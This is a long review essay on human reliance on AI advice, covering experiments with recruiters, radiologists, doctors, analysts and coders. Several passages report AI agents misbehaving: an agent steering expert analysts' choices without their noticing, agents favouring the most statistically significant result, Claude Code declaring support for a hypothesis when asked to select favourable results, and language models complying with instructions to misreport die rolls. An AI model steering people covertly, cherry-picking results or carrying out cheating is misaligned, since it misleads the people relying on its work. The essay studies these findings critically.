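In Shaw and Nave's third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice.

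The rewards and feedback also raised unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. With a faulty AI available, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Access to wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the rewards and feedback and by about 19 points with them. People given the rewards and feedback were more accurate both with and without the AI, but they also had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

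Shaw and Nave can't tell whether the money or the feedback caused the effect, because the same people received both. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. Their participants answered hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether this record affected how persuasive the model was.

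With feedback after each conversation, the assistant persuaded people 67% of the time if it had been helpful and 21% if it had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. Four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time did not reliably make these people less likely to be persuaded by it, even though they had read its arguments and could question them. Trust usually began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

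This makes feedback the more plausible cause of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's study, so the improvement may carry over less to work that provides little feedback. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, but the ministry analyst from the first section may never find out whether her estimate of the effect on employment was right. Her situation is closer to that of the group without feedback.

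### What planted errors can measure

A planted error shows how people respond when the AI is wrong. It can't show how often they will face that situation, because the researchers set the rate. Shaw and Nave's figures illustrate how much the rate matters. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3, so if *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right,

average change in accuracy = 25.2*a* − 14.3(1 − *a*)

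The same people with the same habits would lose about six points with an AI that is right 20% of the time and gain about 23 with one that is right 95% of the time. Anyone who quotes the 79.8% as the share of AI errors that people accept at work assumes that errors at work resemble the planted ones and that people meet them in the same frame of mind.

Both teams chose errors that are unusually hard to catch. One team's errors matched people's own intuitions, and the other's concerned details that nobody could check without the film. Many real errors are easier to spot, like a clock reading that is three hours out, and people at work can often look things up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether their participants had checked elsewhere.

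The frequency of planted errors may bias the results in the opposite direction. An attentive person has many more chances to become suspicious of an assistant that is wrong half the time than of one that is wrong once in 50 answers, and research on automation going back to Bainbridge suggests that people stop looking for failures that almost never happen. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore understate how readily people accept rare ones. These studies do not show which bias is larger.

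### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when an AI is more reliable, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he could mark each decision as right or wrong. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

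His prediction came from a simple model in which a recruiter can find the right answer by making an effort, but does so only when the risk of trusting the AI outweighs that effort. She is always right if the AI is useless, because she always checks, and if it is perfect, because she can trust it without checking. Between these extremes, she sometimes trusts the AI when it is wrong, so a more accurate AI can lower joint accuracy.

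Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and they followed its recommendations more often. The effect on the recruiters' own accuracy was much weaker. Those with the less accurate AI scored higher, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, not when decisions were marked simply as right or wrong.

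Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out approximate accuracy figures from the regression results.

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

His figures change how the experiment should be read. Recruiters with the better AI would have reached 85% accuracy by accepting every recommendation. They scored more than ten points lower, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its recommendations and usually been wrong when they did. By this measure, as Collins points out, they relied on the AI too little.

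Dell'Acqua reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a statistical analysis in which recruiters' performance falls the more often they follow the better AI. That analysis compares the two imperfect AIs and attributes the whole difference in accuracy to how often recruiters followed them. But the groups also differed in their effort and in the advice they received, so following the AI may not explain the whole difference. The model also rests on the assumption that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

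Retellings have overstated the result. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. According to the paper, every version of the AI improved average performance. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more favourably, so recruiters may have responded to the wording instead of the ten-point difference in accuracy. He doubts the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

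The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people put in less effort when they believe an AI is good. Whether that harms the decision depends on what their effort would have added. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters were more inclined to overrule the AI, so they did better than inexperienced recruiters when working with the weaker AI and worse when working with the stronger AIs.

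### Radiologists who already have the evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied an AI's own errors rather than errors planted by researchers. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. In four setups, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was the algorithm published with CheXpert, which was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and did not use the clinical histories. The researchers judged accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, since most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

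The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Access to the clinical history did, so the radiologists had something to contribute. They also took the AI into account, as their estimates moved towards its predictions. Gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI help improved diagnoses when the algorithm was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. It also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

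Suppose a radiologist is almost certain that a lung is clear, and the algorithm gives a 40% chance of disease. If she moves her estimate halfway to 40%, she may weaken a good judgement because of an uncertain prediction. If the algorithm instead gives a 99% chance, moving halfway leaves her estimate far too low.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake is correlation neglect, as in the wrist example. It matters more here than in ChatBench because radiologists and the algorithm share so much evidence. In the researchers' mathematical analysis, correlation neglect can leave a person worse off than without the AI, but giving the AI too little weight can't.

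The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. For most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely both together. Many more cases would go to both if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own assessments. The calculation assumes that radiologists would keep making the same mistakes, so it applies to people who have not been trained to weigh such predictions. It also relies on an algorithm from 2019, and a stronger one would presumably be assigned more cases.

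### Doctors with chatbots

Language models give doctors an explanation as well as a number, and the explanation can also mislead them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) compared doctors who received faulty recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the recommendations. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and specifies that the assessors should not know which group a doctor was in.

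Doctors given faulty recommendations scored about 73%, and those given error-free ones about 85%. The researchers had planted errors in only three of the six cases, so if the other three were unaffected, the difference on the faulty cases was about twice the overall difference. Training in AI evidently didn't protect these doctors. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice made doctors do worse than they would have alone. Some of the difference is the benefit of correct advice that only one group received on those three cases.

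*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial, which gives an idea of that benefit. It tested ordinary access to a language model, with no planted errors, among 60 doctors trained to use AI. Doctors with access scored about 71%, compared with about 43% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored higher than either group.

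*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American trial, found that access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. That comparison isn't quite fair to the doctors, because the researchers wrote careful prompts for the model when it worked alone, and the doctors had no training in prompting. Some doctors may have asked poor questions and received poor answers, rather than under-relying on the model by rejecting good ones.

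### When the AI is better than the person

Older research on advice gave reason to expect under-reliance throughout. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people who see another person's estimate typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred their own forecasts, even though the algorithm's were better.

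The puzzle solvers may have been so much more willing to follow AI because they could consult it before forming a view. The online workers in ChatBench had to answer first, and they gave GPT-4o's evidence far too little weight. But participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and they changed their minds readily. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a line of text stating the answer, which suggests that presentation matters as well as order. Radiologists who saw only a probability were given no argument for it.

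The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance also depends on the system's accuracy. Someone who follows 80% of an AI's wrong answers and 93% of its right ones will over-rely more often than under-rely if the AI is right half the time, but under-rely more often if it is right 95% of the time.

The broadest evidence on the net effect of AI help is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (2024). They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did substantially better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

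That average matters less in practice than whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining them beat both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI have little basis for overruling it. Combinations also seemed to do better at creating content than at making decisions, but few of the experiments involved creation, and the gain there could have been due to chance.

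The better of the two is a demanding baseline because it requires knowing in advance which one is better. An employer can find that out for a single repeated task by testing both, but when the work varies and the AI's capability is uneven, the answer changes from case to case. A person who is worse than the AI on average may still be the only one able to catch its failures.

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested systems that classify or predict, and all of them were published before current language models came out. On many well-defined tasks, AI has since gone from performing worse than people to performing better. If the pattern in the older experiments still holds, a person who reviews each AI answer on those tasks now tends to lower accuracy, as the recruiters did with the 85%-accurate AI.

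## Experiments in which an agent does the work and an expert decides

The recruiters and radiologists judged one case at a time, and researchers had an answer key, or something close to one, for every case. Someone who works with an agent instead receives a finished piece of work that contains many choices, some with no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still decides what to measure, how to read ambiguous evidence and what to do next. The company tested that assumption on its own coding agent, Claude Code.

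### The farm cooperative

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative sells its members an advisory service, and about 40% of them have signed up. The board wants to know whether to subsidise the service for everyone or close it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the board's test is whether the service raises farm productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board never defines productivity. The analysts were well qualified to define it themselves. According to the same report, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out what caused what.

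They had to make four choices before making a recommendation, each between two defensible options. They could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare members of the scheme with non-members by adjusting for known differences between them, or by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after enrolment began. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones. Each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

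For each choice each analyst faced, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option. It had instructions not to distort the data and to back down if the evidence supported the other option.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would be about 50%, even if every analyst strongly preferred yield per hectare, because the coin would favour that option only half the time. The paper's main estimate is a difference: how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If *f* is the share of choices that follow the agent,

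effect = *f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1

so 86% becomes 72 percentage points. The smaller number is easier to interpret. As long as nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, the coin settled about 72 choices in every 100. The other 28 would have gone the same way whatever the agent argued, and half of those happened to match the coin, which brings the total to 86.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the agreement for each choice, and the formula turns each figure into an approximate effect.

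| Choice | Options | Followed the agent | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of cost | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% | 62 points |

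The coin had the largest effect on the choice of what to measure. This casts some doubt on the usual assumption that the human analyst understands the client, because choosing a measure depends heavily on what the client cares about.

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent had argued for an option. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then favoured the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, so people do sometimes change their minds for reasons of their own. The paper reports a difference of 53 points, compared with 72 for all choices. Having a view beforehand may have made analysts somewhat harder to sway, but those who stated one may also have known the most about that choice.

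### From the choices to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided which recommendation the agent would favour, but the agent had much less influence here. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. Analysts could also recommend a compromise, a further year's trial. The paper's main estimate of the effect is 17 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.069. According to TecnoAndroid, this value comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.14. Without adjustment for the analysts' characteristics, the one-tailed value is 0.037. A modest effect is plausible, but 50 people are too few to establish it.

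Obozrevatel reports the researchers' explanation that by this stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. But the estimate depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A rule fitted to so few people can look more accurate than it is, so the 82% result needs to be replicated in a new sample.

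An agent can influence a recommendation without arguing for it, by persuading the analyst to use a particular measure. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst who accepts the agent's case for measuring yield per hectare will recommend extending the service, and one who accepts its case for measuring yield per unit of cost will recommend closing it. Both can truthfully say that they based their recommendations on the data.

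There is less evidence that analysts went against their own estimates to agree with the agent. The agent's lean led to a 23-point increase in the rate of recommendations that contradicted the analyst's own estimate, but the *p*-value was 0.110.

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% ever mentioned the agent. Of those who filled in the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit. Mediafax reports that analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as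 the rest.

The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret. Someone asked to explain why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason about farming, and few people name the textbook or colleague they got it from. Some of the repeated arguments were presumably standard ones that a trained analyst would have given anyway, but that can't explain the near-verbatim copying.

The finding about ownership is harder to explain away. If people who claim a recommendation as their own followed the coin as much as people who don't, then feeling that you made a decision is almost no evidence that you did. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A manager who asks an analyst to defend a report also gets an incomplete picture. A fluent defence shows that the analyst understands the argument,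 but the agent may have supplied it.

### Influence, error and abdication

None of this counts as over-reliance, because both options were sound. An analyst who made all four choices by coin toss could still have produced a respectable analysis.

A stronger objection, from TecnoAndroid, is that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. This is true of any single analyst. Someone who thinks two options are equally good loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests, and saves the time of arguing.

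Still, the coin decided which argument each analyst heard. If the analysts had weighed the case for both options and found one better, they would mostly have chosen the same option whichever way the coin fell. Instead, about 72 choices out of 100 depended on the coin. The analysts were responding to a good case for one side, usually without an equally good case for the other. The paper does not establish whether they were persuaded or simply went along.

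Commentary in 凤凰网 goes much further, comparing the trial to the film *Inception* and quoting Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who describes the result as classic subliminal manipulation. The comparison doesn't fit well, because the agent made its case openly, in text that the analysts could read and dispute, and they later recalled most of what they had chosen. The researchers did hide that a coin toss had decided which side the agent took.

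They also made the agents lean more strongly than an ordinary agent might, so that they could measure the effect. Obozrevatel reports their warning that everyday influence may be weaker, depending on the specialist's own views, how clearly the client has defined the task and how the particular model behaves. The 86% is therefore an estimate of the effect when an agent argues firmly for an option, on one invented task, with a client who left the key term undefined. Specifying yield per hectare would have removed one of the choices.

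The trial's one result about quality favours the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. The difference in error rates, 55% against 6%, is too large to be due to chance. But the 11 had chosen their own group, and Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average, which could explain much of the difference. On a generous reading, the result suggests that an agent can improve the analysis while reducing the analyst's share in it. Testing this would have required randomly assigning some analysts to work without AI.

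Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, and Herdagdelen was in its fellows programme, so the developer was studying its own product. But the main finding does not obviously favour the product, and the researchers registered the four main quantities. The results that do favour Claude Code, on speed and errors, have the weakest design. A repeat by outsiders, using another company's agent and a real client, would be more useful than further analysis of these 50 people.

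### Leans that nobody assigned

A coin toss set the leans, so they cancelled out across the analysts. An agent's ordinary leans wouldn't cancel out, because everyone who uses the same model gets much the same ones. If ten analysts with different habits study the cooperative and disagree, the board learns that the answer depends on how one measures productivity. But they will probably agree if they all use an agent that leans towards measuring it as yield per hectare, and the board may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

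Agents left to themselves tend to favour the analysis that gives the most statistically significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues had them work on replays of a famous study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger of the minimum wage and employment in fast-food restaurants. The agents could choose among four measures of employment, such as total headcount or full-time employees only, and among ways of controlling for fixed differences. Depending on the option, they were between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose it when it gave the most significant result.

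Yet when two other AI models reviewed the analyses, they judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. AI reviewers may share the agents' blind spots, but a human reading a single report couldn't see the bias either, because headcount and full-time employment are both reasonable measures and the bias lies in the pattern across many analyses.

An agent's expectations about the world also affect its conclusions. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents assessed the same medical evidence of harm under different descriptions of the exposure. They always concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was described as alcohol, which one would expect to cause harm, but only 12% of the time when the description made harm surprising. Some of that gap came from the agents' choices of method, such as whether to adjust for patients' later clinic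 visits and medication. These may result from the exposure, so adjusting for them can hide part of the harm.

More precise instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Telling the agents to estimate the total effect on disease raised the 12% to 28% and narrowed the gap between the two descriptions from 88 points to 72. Also telling them that visits and medication came after the exposure raised the figure to 46% and narrowed the gap to 54 points.

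A user can also bias an agent's conclusion, deliberately or not. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, with 20 runs per agent under each prompt. One prompt included an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. The verdicts of OpenAI's Codex did not clearly change.

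Claude Code did roughly the reverse of what happened at the farm cooperative, where the leans affected the analysis and the recommendation mostly followed from the numbers. Here the recommendation changed while the numbers stayed the same. Readers would have caught this if they looked at the table of estimates, but not if they read only the conclusion.

### Giving a machine a goal

Anyone who tells an agent to select favourable results knows what they are asking for. People can be less explicit by setting a goal and leaving the method to the agent. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether this makes people more willing to cheat.

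They used a standard test of honesty. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents on average and someone who reports a six every time earns 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or delegated the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule stating what the machine should report for each number. Some chose one of three sets of example data to train it on: honest reports, reports that were sometimes too high, or only sixes. Others set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

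| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A further study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did so under each method, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues argue that some methods of delegating make cheating feel less wrong than others. A person who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing that this is a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can still think that the machine chose how to get there.

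The number of options could account for part of the last drop, from 50% to 15%. One of the three training sets was honest, but apparently only one of the seven dial positions was, so a person choosing at random would have been honest 33% of the time with the examples and 14% with the dial. Presumably few people chose at random, but some may have settled on a middle position as a vague compromise. The pattern still held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

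Users of current agents mostly write instructions in ordinary language. In a separate test of such instructions, the researchers asked 390 people to write them for a human agent and for a machine. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with written rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The temptation to cheat therefore seems to come more from being able to stay vague than from dealing with a machine.

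Human and AI agents both nearly always carried out honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, many of the 975 human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they lost money by doing so. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. A human subordinate is therefore a partial check on a dishonest manager, and giving the job to one of these models removed most of that check.

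Newer models may well refuse more often. In their study of coding agents and significant results, Gunsilius and colleagues found that Claude explicitly refused a request to pick the most compelling finding. They warn that the refusal doesn't show Claude's analyses were free of selection.

Köbis and colleagues also tried six ways of adding a warning to the models' instructions. The most effective across the four models was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. Such a ban works only if someone foresees the particular form of cheating, and a user who hopes the model will cheat has no reason to include one.

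### Catching an agent's mistakes

Many of an agent's choices do have right answers, and in those cases the person's task is to notice when the agent is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Each participant received three kinds of output: correct code, code with a defect that made the project's automatic checks fail, and code with a silent defect, which passed the checks and produced nothing that looked wrong. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze and heart rate, and asked how confident they were.

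Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were often highly confident when they missed them. Although most made some effort to investigate, they ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have revealed the defect, or misread such evidence when they saw it.

A person who actively checks an agent's work can still miss an error. Suppose an agent writes a program to average a column of prices, and the program skips the last row. If the person does a generic check, running it on the real file and seeing whether the result is plausible, the faulty program will pass. Testing it on prices of 1, 1 and 10, whose average is 4, would expose the error. Both checks take about a minute, but only someone who has thought about how the program might fail would choose the second.

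However, people might miss silent defects either because they stop paying attention or because these defects are harder to find than visible ones. A failed check prompts people to look harder, but it also shows that a defect exists and may help them find it. Comparing visible with silent defects therefore does not separate the two explanations. Warning some participants that the code contains a defect, without hinting where, would help to do so.

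Interviews the same researchers held with 12 regular AI users suggest that attention is part of it. One said that once the AI had proved reliable on a task, they stopped examining its work. Another rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless something failed to work. Usage records also suggest that people check less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that full automatic approval in Claude Code rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. The interviewees also gave sensible reasons for checking less, such as low stakes and a shortage of time. Checking everything would use up much of the time that the agent saves.

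Experiments on finished code also leave out some of what supervisors do. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it as it runs and reviewing the result. A developer who has ruled out most bad options in advance may review quickly without much risk. The interviews can't show how well these practices work, and people who feel confident while missing defects might also overrate their planning.

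When an agent operates a computer, clicking through websites and filling in forms, finding an error can take a long time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining errors as a separate problem. A user who sees that an agent has booked the wrong flight still has to work out whether it misread the date, chose the wrong airport or acted on an ambiguous request. Users may also change their standards after seeing the results, so what counts as an error isn't always fixed when the agent starts.

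### Believed and measured speed

If people misjudge how carefully they check an agent's work, they may also misjudge how much it helps them. METR tested this in "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

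The developers, who knew the code intimately, predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. After finishing the work, they still estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, because the tools are more than a year old and developers who know a project that well have less to gain from help than newcomers do. The study also measured time, not the quality of decisions. The mismatch between what developers believed and what was measured remains more relevant, because it concerns how people judge their own work. Waiting for a machine to type may feel easier than typing, but how easy work feels is a poor measure of how long it takes.

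METR started a larger study in August 2025 and described its problems in "We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design" (2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The effect had probably changed direction since the first study, but the experiment had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how many minutes to count towards each task.

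The missing tasks were probably the ones where developers expected AI to help most, which would make the measured gains too small. But similar expectations proved wrong in 2025, and METR could no longer check them because the developers would not do the tasks without AI.

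## Studies of unaided judgement after a period of AI use

Some of METR's developers refused to give up AI for half of their tasks, so METR could not find out how well they would have worked without it. Researchers have to take AI away to learn how using it affects a person's own judgement. In a withdrawal study, people practise a task either with AI or alone, preferably assigned at random, and then everyone takes a test without AI.

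Measuring a person's accuracy with the AI can't replace testing them without it, because the AI's answers hide whatever the person has forgotten or never learned. The invented analyst in section 1, for example, got worse at working alone while her results with the agent improved.

People may score low after losing access to AI for reasons other than having used it, so a study needs a comparison group that never had it. A test before the practice period shows whether the groups started at the same level. The final test should also not come immediately after the AI is removed, because scores may then partly reflect annoyance at losing it. Most of the studies below lack at least one of these safeguards.

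### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

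The second trial repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. The third used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with five for practice and three for the test.

| Test without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
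| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, because such people presumably couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers. The filter and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept weak participants like those removed from the control group.

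In the second trial, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before the practice and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping shrank to three points and could be due to chance.

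A skipped problem counted as a wrong answer, so part of each gap comes from people giving up. In the second trial, the AI group solved 79% of the problems it attempted and the control group 83%, which leaves a gap of about four points that skipping doesn't explain. Some of this may be a narrow effect of practice, since one of the three test problems in both fraction trials was a repeat from the practice phase, and the control group had already had to work it out.

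Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second trial how they had used the assistant. Of the AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the control group, although the two had done much the same work. These non-users must have been more able or more diligent to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. The results therefore don't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those may have been too easy to reveal the difference.

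The researchers suggest two reasons why people give up sooner. Working alone may feel slow and tiring to someone who has just had answers in seconds. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do, so they may underestimate their chances and quit. The trials tested neither idea. Another possibility is that participants, who were on flat pay, didn't care to finish once they had lost a convenient tool. The session took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

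### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 participants for longer, through three sessions over four weeks. In each session participants judged four news pictures with headlines, two real and two fake, then discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally they judged new items alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search, with instructions to argue people out of wrong answers and support them in right ones.

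The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

The researchers present this as a loss of long-term ability, but their other measure doesn't support that reading well. At the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. If people had become worse at spotting fakes, their accuracy should have fallen about as much at the start of a session as at the end. The steeper fall straight after using the chatbot looks more like fatigue or a temporary habit of relying on it, and Rani and colleagues mention both. The study also had no group that did the sessions without AI,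 so boredom with a third round of the same exercise could explain some of the decline.

The study gives better evidence that people didn't learn. After a month of correct, well-argued answers from the chatbot, they were no better at spotting fakes without it. Yet 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to saying it had taught them something.

One possible reason is that the chatbot told people the answer. "Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me" (2023), an earlier experiment by Valdemar Danry and others, compared an AI that explained whether an argument was flawed with one that turned the explanation into a question. People spotted more flawed arguments when the AI asked questions. But they had the AI's help at the time, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged alone.

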